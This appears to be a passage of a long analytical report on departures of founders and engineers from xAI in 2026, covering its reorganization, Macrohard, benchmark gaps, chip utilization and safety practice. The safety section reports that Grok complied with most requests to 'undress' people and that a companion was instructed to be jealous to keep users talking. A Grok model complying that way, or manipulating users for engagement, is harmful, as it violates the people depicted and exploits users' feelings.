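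Some former employees, speaking anonymously, were harsher. The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* accepted that a merger is often a natural time to leave, but found signs that people disliked the direction Musk had taken the company. The former employees complained mostly about xAI's failure to get ahead of its rivals and its neglect of safety, which Musk answered separately.

### How far the reorganization explains the exits

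Musk's account fits Wu and Ba better than the engineers. Both founders had reportedly lost duties before they left, and neither reasoning nor research had its own group in the new structure. One would expect this if the reorganization had eliminated their positions, whether Musk dismissed them or they resigned because they had little left to run.

The reorganization cannot have forced Kazemi out, because he resigned in late January and it took place "a few days" before 11 February. Salehian announced his departure in the week before the staff meeting, so the reorganization might have forced him out, but he had his own plan and gave no hint that he had lost his job. The engineers who left to found companies would also have needed some time to find partners and agree on an idea, which suggests that at least some of them were planning to leave before Musk drew up the four groups.

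The engineers' statements are not conclusive either. A dismissed engineer can announce a start-up the next morning, and will attract investors more easily by appearing to have left by choice. Musk had the opposite motive, to present resignations as dismissals. Kazemi's account is the most convincing because the date of his resignation supports it and because he criticized xAI openly, which few of Musk's former employees do.

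Musk's remark about the early stages of a company explains more of the exits than his talk of parting ways. People who enjoy small teams and new problems tend to leave when a company grows, and several of these engineers immediately started new companies. But if that is why they left, they chose to go, and the reorganization did not require it. The remark is also hard to disprove, since anyone who leaves a young company can be called an early-stage person afterwards.

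More than 80 people had left xAI "in recent months" by 24 April, according to QOSHE's *Inside the xAI exodus* (2026). If that period began in January, xAI was losing staff at a rate of roughly a quarter of its workforce a year, well above the estimate of just under 10% for the first six weeks. These later departures are a better test of whether Musk had removed the people who did not suit a larger company and promoted those who did. If he had, the losses should have slowed after February, and his chosen leaders should have stayed.

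Musk was right that some people had not left by choice. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok's models had left since the merger through "layoffs, firings and voluntary departures". Wayt's sources did not say how many people left in each of these ways.

Most of the leaders Musk had chosen soon left. Pohlen left within weeks of taking over Macrohard, Zhang left on 12 March, and by 28 March The Next Web (2026) reported that Kroiss had left too. Madaan, the only leader who was not a founder, was not among these departures. Musk may have misjudged who suited the later stage, or the new jobs may have been no better than the old ones. On the day Zhang left, about a month after presenting the four groups, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

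## Reports of pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic

The Financial Times described trouble in xAI's technical team a month before Musk said the company needed rebuilding. On 10 February 2026, the day Jimmy Ba resigned, it reported that his exit followed tensions over demands to improve the models' performance. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Musk was pushing to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that some employees complained of unrealistic expectations about technical progress and thought xAI's leaders had promised Musk too much. The Financial Times also reported that Musk was reviewing managers who seemed to be underperforming.

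The employees are unnamed. Reuters, Il Sole 24 Ore and Fortune all attribute the story to the Financial Times, so they count as one source. Earlier reporting by The Information independently confirms that Musk was dissatisfied with Grok, but not that he was asking for too much.

The complaint about promises also suggests that some of the pressure may have started with xAI's leaders rather than Musk, if they told him that a model would be ready sooner than their teams could build it. They had a reason to be optimistic, since Musk had demoted and fired people during 2025, and a manager who gave him a slow but honest estimate risked being next. Ba ran research and reported to Musk, so he could have made such promises himself or had to keep promises that others had made, but it is not clear which.

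The report named two disappointing products, Macrohard and Grok's AI companions.

### Macrohard

Musk announced Macrohard in August 2025 and named it as a joke about Microsoft. He argued that because software companies do not manufacture hardware themselves, "it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI", as quoted in Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls*. In practice, xAI was trying to build an AI white-collar worker.

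An AI agent of this kind works in a loop. It receives information about a computer, such as an image of the screen, and picks an action, such as a click or a typed command. Then it checks the result and picks the next action. Office work can take hundreds of these steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose an agent cannot recover from a mistake:

- with 99% of steps correct, it finishes a 50-step task 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰)
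- with 99% of steps correct, it finishes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰)
- with 99.9% of steps correct, it finishes a 500-step task 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰)

To do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, an agent must make a tenth as many errors per step. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which makes the problem less severe, but long tasks remain much harder than short ones.

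Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as Macrohard's competitors. Both were already popular and focused on programming, where a computer can check the results. Much other office work, such as writing a sales plan, is harder to check and so harder to train a model to do. xAI was trying to match its rivals in programming while also attempting this harder work.

Company insiders told Business Insider that Macrohard went through several leaders and had trouble scaling up. Two of its leaders left in February. Musk then put Toby Pohlen, an xAI founder, in charge, but he left after 16 days. Nearly two dozen engineers had identified themselves online as working on the project. By March most of them had left xAI or changed teams, including more than a dozen who departed within a month. The full team may have been larger, but losing that many engineers so quickly would delay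 most projects.

That month xAI reportedly put Macrohard on "pause". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, called the project the company's biggest AI bet and blamed the loss of talent for stalling it. But the project had changed leaders repeatedly and struggled to scale up before most of these people left, so the departures cannot fully explain the stall. Some of the engineers may have left because the project was already in trouble.

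On 11 March, Musk announced that Macrohard, also called "Digital Optimus", was a joint project of xAI and Tesla, according to Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026). Grok would act as the "master conductor/navigator" for an agent that controls a computer. The project was part of the agreement under which Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI. Electrek noted that Musk had said in September 2024 that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI", and that Tesla shareholders were suing him over his decision to found xAI. By the time of the announcement, seven months after Macrohard's launch, most of the engineers known to have worked on it at xAI had left the project.

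### The AI companions

Grok's companions are animated characters that people talk to for entertainment or company. They are meant to bring people back often and keep them talking. They compete with ChatGPT and with specialist services such as Character.ai, where users chat with invented characters.

Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that the companions drew less engagement than xAI expected, which frustrated Musk. Without knowing what xAI expected, it is hard to tell whether people disliked the characters or the target was too high.

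The companions' weak results are poor evidence of the quality of Tony Wu's work. A companion has to answer quickly, sound convincing and remember earlier conversations. Wu's team specialized in slow, step-by-step reasoning, which is of little use in casual conversation. Macrohard depended much more on that research, because an agent has to plan its steps and detect when one has failed.

### "Stuck in the catch-up phase"

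Three days after the Financial Times report, two former employees anonymously criticized xAI on different grounds, including its approach to safety, in The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. One had left earlier in 2026 and the other before the February reorganization.

The employee who left in 2026 said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". He said it worked very fast but never produced a "step function change" (a sudden large improvement) over what OpenAI or Anthropic had released. He also said that leaders disagreed about which features to build first and that infighting sometimes stalled progress.

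His former colleague thought xAI could not beat OpenAI by doing what OpenAI had done a year earlier. "There's almost zero risky bet", he said, and claimed the company would not try anything nobody had done before.

The complaint in the Financial Times was that the target was unrealistic, which more time or a lower target could have addressed. The two men who spoke to The Verge objected to the target itself. Vahid Kazemi, the engineer who found it boring that every lab was building the same thing, was closer to their view.

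There is a good case for copying, though, because a lab that starts late can see which methods worked for others and skip the experiments that failed. xAI had done this with reasoning models, releasing its own five months after OpenAI's first. A lab with a lot of money and chips can close most of a gap this way, but it can't take the lead by copying, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy.

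The employees' criticism is also somewhat exaggerated, though they were right that xAI had not stayed ahead. Grok 4 set a record on Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025, so xAI had briefly led on at least one difficult test. Macrohard was also a risky project, since nobody had simulated a whole software company, although its first goal was to compete with existing coding tools.

### Grok's standing in February 2026

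Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, combines ten tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, gives equal weight to four categories, according to The Decoder: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. A model can therefore fall 10 points behind by scoring 10 points lower in all four categories or 40 points lower in only one.

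| Model | Company | Score | Date of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 42 | Model released in July 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 48 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 49 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 50 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | about 53 | 7 February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57 | 19 February 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | xAI | 48 | March 2026 |
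| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 57 | March 2026 |

The approximate scores for Grok 4 (about 42) and Claude Opus 4.6 (about 53) come from subtraction. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* puts Grok 4.20 at 48, six points above Grok 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) puts it four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.6 was in first place when Wu and Ba resigned, having taken the lead days earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026). Grok 4 was about 11 points behind. Grok 4 was seven months old by then, and xAI had since released Grok 4.1, so the gap between the companies' newest models may have been somewhat smaller.

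Grok 4.20 did not close the gap. Grok 4 was about 8 points behind the best model in January, and Grok 4.20 was 9 points behind in March. xAI gained 6 points in the eight months between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, while the top score rose 7 points between January and 19 February. This fits the former employee's description of a company that worked fast without getting ahead. It is also a problem for Musk's argument that a lab's speed matters more than its position, because on this measure xAI was not moving faster than its rivals.

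Human voters saw almost no gap. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, xAI ranked second in March 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these ratings, which work like chess ratings:

- Anthropic: 1,503
- xAI: 1,495
- Google: 1,494
- OpenAI: 1,481

Under the Elo formula used in chess, a model rated d points higher should win a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 51% of the time. They would prefer xAI's answer to OpenAI's about 52% of the time. These ratings may include models that xAI released after the two founders left.

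Grok 4.20 also set a record for declining to answer factual questions it could not answer correctly. It made up an answer to only 22% of them, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The Arena ratings and the index probably conflict because they measure different things. Arena voters judge the answers to their own questions and may reward a pleasant style as well as accuracy. Half of the index depends on agents and programming, where a model has to complete a task. Businesses pay for that ability, and Macrohard needed it. So Grok was a competitive chatbot in early 2026 but well behind in the abilities Musk cared about most.

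### Half a million chips

A shortage of hardware does not explain the gap. The Information reported in April 2026 that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia graphics processors, one of the largest collections any AI developer had disclosed. But xAI was using only about 11% of their computing power, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%, and called 11% appallingly low.

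The figure is for model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or addition. MFU is the number of operations per second that the model's training strictly needs, divided by the maximum the chips could perform. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per adjustable number for each token, two to produce the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the model.

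Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion adjustable numbers that trains on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose that it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100:

- operations needed: 6 × 10¹¹ per token × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴
- maximum speed: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second
- time at 40% utilization: 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days
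- time at 11% utilization: 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.5 million seconds, or about 63 days

The lab with 11% utilization takes a month and a half longer than its rival to train the same model. If the first attempt fails, starting over takes it another two months, compared with less than three weeks for its rival.

Some capacity is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from one another. When thousands of chips share one job, a single slow or broken one can hold up the rest. More capacity is lost between jobs, because training uses chips less steadily than serving a finished model to customers does. Training is "bursty", as The Information put it, since researchers run an experiment and then use far fewer chips while they study the results and decide what to try next. A cluster that ran at 40% of capacity during training but trained for only 6.6 hours a day would average 11%.

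If the 11% applied to all 500,000 of xAI's chips, they did as much useful work as 55,000 chips would at 100%. A rival at 40% would need only 137,500 chips to match that. The comparison is rough because the chips were probably of different generations and some were serving Grok's users instead of training models. Even so, xAI's lead in computing power was much smaller than its lead in number of chips.

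The memo's figure covers a few weeks in the spring of 2026, after Wu, Ba and about a dozen senior engineers had left. Utilization depends on people who know how to divide a job among chips and restart it after a failure. The low figure may have resulted from the departures, so it does not show that xAI was wasting as much capacity in February. Longer hours do not make badly coordinated chips run faster, so the figure does suggest that xAI's problems went beyond a lack of effort.

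Musk was still trying to reduce this waste in November 2026. He warned engineers that they could be fired for "wasting GPUs" (graphics processors), while Anthropic and Google were paying SpaceX billions of dollars for computing capacity, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Where Musk and his employees disagreed

Musk agreed with much of the criticism. "Grok is currently behind in coding", he said at a conference in March, as quoted by Futurism. He hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from the coding company Cursor. He and a colleague also went back through rejected job applications for good candidates they had missed, and he publicly apologized to people xAI had turned down.

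Musk and xAI employees disagreed about why the company was behind. Musk blamed the way xAI had been built and, in February, people who no longer suited a company of its size. Employees told the Financial Times they thought Grok's training data was holding it back in coding. Replacing managers does not in itself produce better data, which takes time to collect, though a new manager might make it a higher priority.

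They also disagreed about whether Musk's demands were reasonable. Three rivals had already reached the level he wanted, so it was achievable. His deadlines are easier to criticize. In February he predicted that Grok's coding model would be "state of the art" by about mid-May at the latest, but a month later he still described it as behind. xAI's record gave little reason to expect such a quick recovery, since the company had taken eight months to gain 6 points on the index. It did not get back to within two points of the leader until August 2026, with Grok 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

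Pressure to catch up is one of the better-supported explanations for Ba's exit, because Musk's statements and the index both confirm that xAI was behind. The evidence linking that pressure to Ba is weaker, since it comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that he left after the tensions, which may not have caused his exit. The report also does not establish whether he resigned because he thought the demands were impossible or lost his standing because he had not met them. Both are consistent with the duties he reportedly lost before leaving.

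## Former employees' accounts of safety at xAI

Two former employees told The Verge that xAI had largely given up on safety and was stuck catching up with its rivals. Hayden Field reported their remarks on 13 February 2026 in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, and did not name the two men or describe either as a founder.

The former employee who had left earlier in 2026 said xAI had let its safety team go, and that its models now got little or no safety review beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI", he said. He thought the loss of the team was part of the reason Grok had turned to sexual content. He said many of his colleagues disliked that content and the company's disregard for safety.

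The other man left before the February reorganization. He said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the chatbot or the image model. He blamed Musk, who in his view saw safety as a kind of censorship and was trying to make the model "more unhinged".

TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* says only that at least one of the two had left before that week's departures. Even if the other stayed into early February, he would have seen almost nothing of the new structure. Field separately noticed that Musk's published organization chart included no safety team.

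"Zero safety" is an exaggeration. By then xAI had published a risk framework and several model cards with test results, and its filters caught many dangerous requests. The claim that hardly anyone was left to do this work has better support.

### How changes reached users

The man who left in 2026 said xAI made many release decisions in a group chat on X that included Musk and the whole company. His former colleague said engineers would immediately "push to prod", or put new code into the live product, and that for a long time nobody reviewed it first.

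At most large software companies, an engineer writes a change, a colleague reviews it and automated tests run. The company may then try it on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. An AI developer would normally also test how the new version responds to attempts to misuse it. Skipping these steps saves time on every release, but the public then finds many of the mistakes before the company does.

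A group chat can settle a question in minutes, and anyone who wanted to object would have to do so in front of Musk and all their colleagues. "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants", the second man said.

His account of missing reviews is plausible. The code update that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025 restored old instructions by accident, a mistake that a careful reviewer might have caught. But he gave no dates, and "for a long time" suggests that xAI eventually started reviewing changes. xAI had promised in May 2025 to control who could edit Grok's standing instructions, so he may have been describing an earlier period.

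### The safety team before and after December 2025

xAI never had many safety specialists. For most of 2025 its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early February 2026. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

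Three of the few senior people who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour at xAI announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, and none gave a reason. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Intelligibberish is a little-known website, but the timing and job descriptions it gives match the Post's.

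Mu left xAI about two months before Tony Wu and Ba resigned in February, though some accounts place his exit in the same week as theirs. In his farewell post, he said he had led the safety team through its first risk framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training.

X began offering users the photo-editing feature on 29 December, about three or four weeks after the three announced their departures. xAI had launched its sexualized companion and Spicy Mode months earlier, while they were still there, so their absence may not explain the flood of sexualized images. One person who worked on the image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" people were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

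The man who called safety a "dead org" was therefore probably wrong to treat the loss of the team as a cause of Grok's turn to sexual content, because most of that content came before the loss. The three leaders might have objected to the December feature if they had stayed, but safety staff had not stopped the earlier features.

It is also unclear whether xAI dismissed its safety staff. "Let go" usually means dismissed, but the three leaders announced their own exits. xAI may have fired some people while others resigned, and there is no good evidence that Musk abolished the team in a single decision.

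### Warnings about sexual content

The Post's reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Some of those people may also have spoken to The Verge, so the two articles may not be independent. The Post's account is the stronger of the two because of the documents.

In the spring of 2025, xAI asked the employees who prepared Grok's training data to sign a waiver warning that the job would expose them to sexual and violent material that might be traumatizing. xAI had earlier told several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer that rule had changed, and people working on Grok's audio were training it on sexually explicit conversations.

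Musk left his government post in May and began spending much of his time at xAI's offices. In many meetings he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Ani, one of the companions, was instructed to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. A companion that makes people feel guilty about leaving would do well on Musk's measure, regardless of its effect on them.

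Safety teams at X, the social network, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Platforms usually catch child abuse images by comparing each upload with a database of known ones, but an image that Grok has just created or altered is not in the database, so it does not automatically trigger a warning. X's staff also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, even though the two companies had merged in March 2025.

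Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. In January, Musk said he was not aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors, and that Grok refused to produce anything illegal. He attributed any exceptions to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which he said xAI would fix immediately. That is a poor description of what happened, because most people who misused the feature simply asked Grok to undress someone.

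The scandal also brought xAI new users. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and it climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten free iPhone apps. Some of the increase may have come from publicity rather than people who wanted the images. Either way, anyone at xAI who wanted the feature switched off would have had to argue against the growth Musk had been asking for.

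### Musk's reply

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted some of Field's quotations on X without comment, and Musk replied. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* reproduces the reply. "Everyone's job is safety", Musk wrote, and he mocked the alternative as a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said that Tesla made the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket, though neither company had a safety team. He also said that NASA trusted SpaceX's Dragon capsule more than any other spacecraft to carry astronauts.

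One serious argument against a separate safety department is that engineers who can send it every worry may stop worrying themselves. They usually know best how their own system can fail, and they can fix a fault while designing it, whereas a reviewer at the end can only ask for a delay. A department that cannot stop a release may also reassure the public without protecting anyone. xAI had safety staff when Grok praised Hitler and when the company added sexual content, but they prevented neither.

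But Musk ran xAI, so if its safety team had no power, he could have given it some. Mowshowitz wondered whether Musk was admitting that xAI's earlier safety department had been fake.

Mowshowitz also disputes the comparison with Musk's other companies. He writes that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance, which checks that a rocket is ready to fly. He cites no company documents. A team like Tesla's may deal mainly with factories, whereas SpaceX's teams are closer to what xAI had lost because they work on the safety of the product itself. His evidence about cars is thin. He asked four chatbots which was the safest, and they chose Mazda or Volvo.

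SpaceX and Tesla also answer to outside bodies. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses SpaceX's launches, and the US road safety regulator can make Tesla recall its cars. NASA had to certify Dragon before using it for regular astronaut flights, so it trusted the spacecraft partly because it had checked SpaceX's work and could refuse to certify it. In February 2026, xAI did not need approval from any US agency to release a new version of Grok.

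Rockets and chatbots also fail in different ways. An engineer trying to get a rocket to orbit is already working on safety, because a rocket that explodes won't get there. But a chatbot that explains how to make a poison has done what the user asked, and the conversation may even raise user active seconds, so someone has to look for that kind of failure on purpose. Tests for help with biological weapons also need specialist knowledge that most software engineers lack.

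SpaceX's record on worker safety is another reason for doubt. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries there, including amputations and one death, as it recalls in *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it provides extensive safety training. These injuries are weak evidence about the safety of its rockets, but they suggest that making safety everyone's job has not always worked at Musk's companies.

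In his reply, Musk did not address the more specific complaints that engineers put changes live without review and that he wanted Grok to be more unhinged.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that in July 2026 Musk himself proposed that leading AI companies examine one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. The proposal makes sense only if a model's own developers can miss dangers, which is also the usual argument for a separate safety team.

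### Safety staff after February 2026

xAI was advertising for safety specialists at about the time Musk dismissed the idea of a safety department. Siddiqui and colleagues report that it began recruiting for its AI safety team after the image scandal. One of the new jobs was to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. xAI also wanted a manager to handle its dealings with law enforcement.

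These two jobs deal with the kind of harm that had just embarrassed the company, and much less with weapons or loss of control, the two risks in its framework. It is unclear how many people xAI hired. The experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute's July index, using evidence up to early June, saw no sign of a meaningful safety team. But xAI revised its risk framework on 30 June, so someone was still working on its safety policy.

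In November 2026 the company denied liability in a lawsuit over fake images of a British lawmaker that someone had made with Grok, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former engineer, has given the most detailed account of safety inside xAI, and he puts most of the blame on Ba. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing. He says Ba fired him for raising concerns about Grok.

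Kim joined in April 2024 and spent most of his time on research tools. He built the platform on which xAI collected training data, and later one that researchers used to study the results of reinforcement learning. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his law firm filed for him, gives this sequence:

- December 2024: Kim wins a promotion, starts reporting to Ba and complains that safety work has too few resources.
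- June 2025: He begins a study of Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser.
- July 2025: After the Hitler posts, he moves to the safety team full-time.
- August 2025: He sends the legal department a report concluding that Grok treats some racial groups worse than others. Ba receives a copy.
- 12 September 2025: He briefs Musk on the project.
- 15 September 2025: Ba tells him the project is "not working out" and fires him, in the week when Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings.

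Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call. That night Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply. Kim alleges that most of the safety team left xAI afterwards.

He also alleges that Ba, the founder responsible for safety, was openly hostile to safety work. He says Ba told people in the autumn of 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he simply wanted to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as fast as possible. He also says Ba called AI safety "useless" when Kim and Hendrycks asked for more safeguards.

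Kim says that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed Grok's new coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. xAI released the model that month even though, by the company's own published figures, it had failed xAI's honesty limit by a wide margin. That supports the idea that xAI put the release ahead of its safety rules, but it is not evidence that anyone misled European regulators.

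Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him, while The Verge's second source blamed Musk directly. They could both be partly right. Musk may have wanted tests for weapons and legal risks while disliking limits on what Grok could say, and Kim himself writes that Musk wanted the models to reject anything he considered "woke". But Ba reported to Musk, and even if Ba was defying his instructions on safety, Musk kept him in charge of it for almost five months after Kim's dismissal.

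Kim has reasons to present events in his own favour, since he is seeking damages and claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. Hendrycks, his best witness, is not independent either. He runs the Center for AI Safety, which appointed Kim its president a week before Kim sued, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). But Hendrycks took part in the call and could testify about it under oath, so Kim would be taking a risk if he had invented it.

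California protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation, so Kim can win his retaliation claim without proving that xAI broke the law with Grok. The main dispute will probably be whether his reports contributed to his dismissal. The timing helps him, since Ba fired him about a month after he reported his findings and three days after he briefed Musk. His choice of laws may cause more trouble. On racial bias, he relies heavily on a passage in the state's government code that reads like a statement of principle, and xAI could argue that a company cannot violate it.

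xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the case. Ba did not immediately respond either, according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. No answer from the companies and no ruling has come to light since, so Kim's allegations remain untested.

None of the founders has given xAI's handling of safety as a reason for leaving. Igor Babuschkin came closest when he left to fund safety research, but he praised Musk and did not criticize the company. The complaints came from lower-ranking employees, and some of the engineers who left in February may have shared their view.

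If Kim's account is accurate, Ba is very unlikely to have left in protest over safety, because he was resisting it. Kim's account of a meeting with Musk on 12 September may better explain why Ba left. Kim says Musk told him that Ba, when asked, could not name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models. If so, Musk had doubts about his head of research five months before Ba resigned, which fits the reports that Ba lost responsibilities before he left. However, this account of the meeting is Kim's recollection of a private conversation, and he is suing the company.

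## The last five founders leave, February and March 2026

Five of Musk's eleven recruits were still at xAI after Jimmy Ba resigned: Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen. All five had left by 27 March, 45 days after Ba's resignation. Three of them had only just taken on more responsibility. Musk had put Pohlen in charge of Macrohard, the project to automate office work, and had given Kroiss the coding group. Zhang had kept Grok Imagine and taken over post-training, which included much of Tony Wu's work.

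### Toby Pohlen

Pohlen announced his exit on X late on Thursday 26 February (Sen, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down*). Business Today's *xAI founding member Toby Pohlen departs* (2026) quotes his summary of the job: "Three years, thousands of PRs, and a million jokes." A PR, or pull request, is a change that a programmer asks colleagues to accept into shared code. Pohlen thanked Musk for teaching him about "execution, speed, and product perfectionism", and Musk thanked him in reply.

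Pohlen had no new job to announce. He wanted to sleep for more than eight hours, write down what he had learnt and think about what to do next. He sounds tired, and he praised his colleagues for working so late, but he had been just as tired 16 days earlier, when Musk presented him as Macrohard's leader. Perhaps he had little say in the appointment, or changed his mind after seeing the state of the project, which had already gone through several leaders.

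### The review by SpaceX and Tesla managers

The Financial Times reported on 13 March that Musk had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, and that they had dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate (Babu, 2026, *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*). Kay (2026), in *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*, reports that xAI had shed dozens of people from the Imagine and Macrohard teams since February, and that Tesla and SpaceX engineers were helping to run the company.

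Engineers from a rocket or car company can tell whether an AI laboratory's software works, whether its chips sit idle and whether two teams are doing the same job. They are less able to judge research, where a month of good work may produce nothing because sensible experiments often fail. The reports do not explain how the auditors decided that someone's work was inadequate.

Staff complained to the Financial Times that the upheaval was hurting morale and holding xAI back. Researchers were still leaving, some because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out and others because rivals had offered them more. Meanwhile, xAI was often offering better pay than before to candidates it had once rejected. Paying more for new staff while dismissing others for poor work makes sense only if the new hires are better or the auditors chose the right people to dismiss.

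### Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang

Dai, who worked on Grok Code, left in the week of 9 March. His reasons are unknown.

Zhang confirmed his exit on X on Thursday 12 March. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that he had taken the blame for problems with the coding product and that Musk had relieved him of his main duties. He then told colleagues he was leaving.

Zhang took the blame for the coding product's faults, although Musk's February plan had put Kroiss in charge of coding. Kay describes Zhang as having led both Grok Code and Grok Imagine, so he may have taken over the job after the reorganization or shared it with Kroiss. Il Sole 24 Ore calls Zhang head of pre-training, which other reports describe as Kroiss's job. Zhang could also have been responsible for the product's faults without running it, since he led post-training, which strongly affects how well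 a model writes code.

However these responsibilities were divided, Zhang had held his for a few months at most. That gave him little time to fix problems, least of all the training data that employees blamed, though he may also have managed the work badly.

### "Not built right first time around"

On the day Zhang left, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg dates the post to 12 March, while The Next Web gives 13 March.

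Musk had been more optimistic in February, when he spoke of people who suited a company's early stages and so attributed any fault to a mismatch between person and job. In March he said the company itself was faulty. He had been chief executive since the founding and had approved its structure, including the four groups he introduced in February, so the criticism applied to his own work as much as to the founders'.

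He also moved his mid-May deadline for a state-of-the-art coding model. Speaking by video to a conference in March, he said he had come from a long meeting about how to catch and pass competitors in coding. "We should probably get there by the middle of this year", he said, according to Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11*.

Musk compared the rebuilding to a similar one at Tesla, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Musk, then Tesla's chairman and main investor, pushed out Martin Eberhard, the co-founder who ran it, and co-founder Marc Tarpenning left soon after. Tesla had two more chief executives before Musk took the job in 2008. It later became the world's most valuable car company, so investors had some reason to give him the benefit of the doubt at xAI.

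But Tesla, as Kay points out, had few competitors in electric cars, whereas xAI was trying to catch OpenAI and Anthropic in a crowded market. A company with no close rival can lose a year to reorganization and still be first. Musk also took over Tesla from other managers, while at xAI he had no predecessor whose decisions needed correcting. And one success is weak evidence for the method, since Tesla might have done as well, or better, if its founders had stayed.

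An engineer who worked at Tesla around the time of its 2010 listing told Kay that Musk came by people's desks every week to ask them to explain their work, and that those who failed to convince him lost their jobs. The xAI audit looks like a larger version of the same habit, with trusted managers asking the questions for Musk.

### Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen

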